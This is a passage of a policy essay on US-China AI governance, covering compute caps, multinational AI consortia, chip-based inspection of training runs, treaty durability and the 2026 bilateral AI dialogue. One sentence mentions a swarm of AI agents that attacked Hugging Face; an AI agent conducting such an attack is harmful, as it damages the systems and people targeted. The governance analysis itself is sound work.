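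Tegmark expects the United States and China each to impose safety standards on its own companies, as both already do for medicines, because neither government wants to lose control to a machine. The two countries wouldn't need to trust each other at first. Once both had standards, they would share an interest in persuading other countries to adopt similar ones. This answers part of Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties, since a country has reason to avoid building something it thinks would destroy it, even without a promise from its rival. But the plan works only if both governments believe the danger is real, because a government that thought it could control AGI would still be tempted to build it.

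The boundary between tool AI and AGI has also become harder to defend since 2024. Companies now earn much of their money from agents, which are general and increasingly autonomous, and a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to other software. Tool AI can be dangerous in war, too. A system that only finds submarines might upset the nuclear balance.

A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than a definition. Aguirre suggests a cap of about 10²⁷ calculations for training a model, roughly twice what Epoch AI thinks xAI used for Grok 4. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a cap of 10²⁴, a thousand times lower. Even Kimi K2 Thinking probably exceeded that cap. The proposals differ so much partly because algorithms keep improving. A cap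 that rules out dangerous models this year may allow them in a few years, so a treaty would have to let its members lower the cap or restrict research on algorithms as well.

Some people would rather have countries build advanced AI together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a multinational consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar have suggested a looser arrangement modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with 61 percent of the votes, so it kept most of the control even though it gave up sole ownership of a new technology.

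An AI project on those lines would appeal to American allies and might stop them worrying that Washington would leave them behind. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival system. The project would be another form of the entente unless it included China, and that would require the United States to share its best methods with the country it most fears. Congress would be very reluctant to agree.

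ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, shows that rivals can work on difficult technology together. The United States, China and Russia are all members and contribute parts. It is also many years late, and research is not due to begin until 2034. Slowness might be an advantage for AI, so long as nobody outside the project was going faster, so MAGIC needs a worldwide ban on rival projects. A body strong enough to enforce that ban would be uncomfortably close to the world government that Caplan warns against.

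### Checking the chips

Any limit on AI development needs a way to detect violations. Satellites can't observe algorithms, but inspectors could check the chips that run them. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The owner would declare each training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether the records matched the declarations.

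Inspectors wouldn't need to check many chips. If a secret project used 1 percent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, however many chips the country had. But sampling works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, so they would also have to watch the factories that make them and follow each shipment to find any the country hadn't declared.

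Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in a RAND report of July 2025, described six ways to verify compliance. One would use security features inside the chips, two would use separate devices attached to them, and three would rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The methods overlap, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent, and Baker and his colleagues caution that the equipment could be abused to concentrate power.

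The politics may be as difficult as the engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained "back doors", after American legislators proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied it. If Beijing suspects that American chips are being used to spy, it is unlikely to accept American security features as a neutral means of inspection. Export controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips, which a system that depends on Nvidia's hardware won't cover. Separate devices that both sides helped to design might be easier to accept.

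### Whether a treaty has to last

Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty would collapse because whichever side cheated first could win. The history of arms control partly supports him. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale only when one of its directors defected in 1989.

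The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles did have inspectors, who watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had developed a missile the treaty forbade. The treaty had kept a dangerous class of weapon out of Europe for three decades, though Aschenbrenner could count it as another broken treaty.

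An AI agreement could be worth having even if it lasted only the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. If it had a 15 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 72 percent chance of lasting two years. A victory meant to keep the world free forever would have to hold for far longer, so it seems unfair to reject a treaty because it might not last while accepting a plan for permanent victory.

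A lead also gives a country some protection if the other side cheats. Suppose both countries stop training more capable models while the United States is seven months ahead, and inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a secret Chinese project. China would have only about a 21 percent chance of hiding the project for the seven months it needed to catch up. If AI research had sped up tenfold, however, China could catch up in about three weeks, and the inspectors would very probably be too late. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore much stronger against an agreement that begins during an intelligence explosion. This is a reason to negotiate early, whereas he would wait until the United States had won.

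### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries made the dialogue official and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

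Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, and they say in the essay's title that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". A channel for reporting incidents can be useful even if the two governments don't trust each other. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident. But the channel doesn't limit what either side is building.

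On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

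That promise would matter if both armies kept it, because a machine could start a war by mistake within minutes. But none of the written statements released after the talks included it, according to VOA. China's account said that AI should stay under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has said what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A commander might keep the promise while approving a thousand targets in an hour on a machine's advice. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, also without any means of verification.

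The two presidents disagreed in public about going further. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back. Xi gives up little by taking this position, since rules that slowed the leading country would help China catch up. His government also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, as a spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has more support at the UN than in a group of democracies.

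The US and Chinese governments chose 27 November for their next round of talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published on 24 November 2026, Gilad Abiri suggested that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would be a sensible start, because each government could enforce such rules on its own companies, much as Tegmark proposes. Such rules would do less about models that a company or an army used in secret.

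### Bargaining from strength

Advocates of a lead say that having one would help secure an agreement, since China has little reason to accept limits while it thinks it can win. Their best precedent is the 1987 missile treaty. In 1983 NATO began to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet ones, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, and two years later both sides agreed to scrap both sets of missiles. The United States might not have got the treaty without missiles to give up.

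Ronald Reagan did give them up, though. The United States could bargain with a lead in AI in the same way only if it were willing to trade some of that lead. It might offer China easier access to chips in return for inspections, for example, or wait 90 days before using each new model if China did too. A country that wants permanent superiority can't make such offers sincerely. It can only demand that its rival accept defeat, and China would have strong reason to hold out and keep building.

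The events of 2026 support both sides to some extent. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, extending them to Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas datacentres, and Xi still met Trump. So pressure hasn't stopped China from talking, but it hasn't produced any limits either. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought the leaders would find farm trade much easier to settle than AI and chips. On 1 December China's commerce ministry called the latest rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

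The wish to win has also made Washington less willing to accept limits on itself. In September, when Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent insists that the military promise has "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of a rule that puts little burden on either side, but a limit on training would affect competition because it would slow the country that is ahead.

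American bargaining power may not last. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, the United States can still offer something China needs. But Chinese companies are already ordering few H200s, and Beijing will give up less to get American chips as Chinese ones improve.
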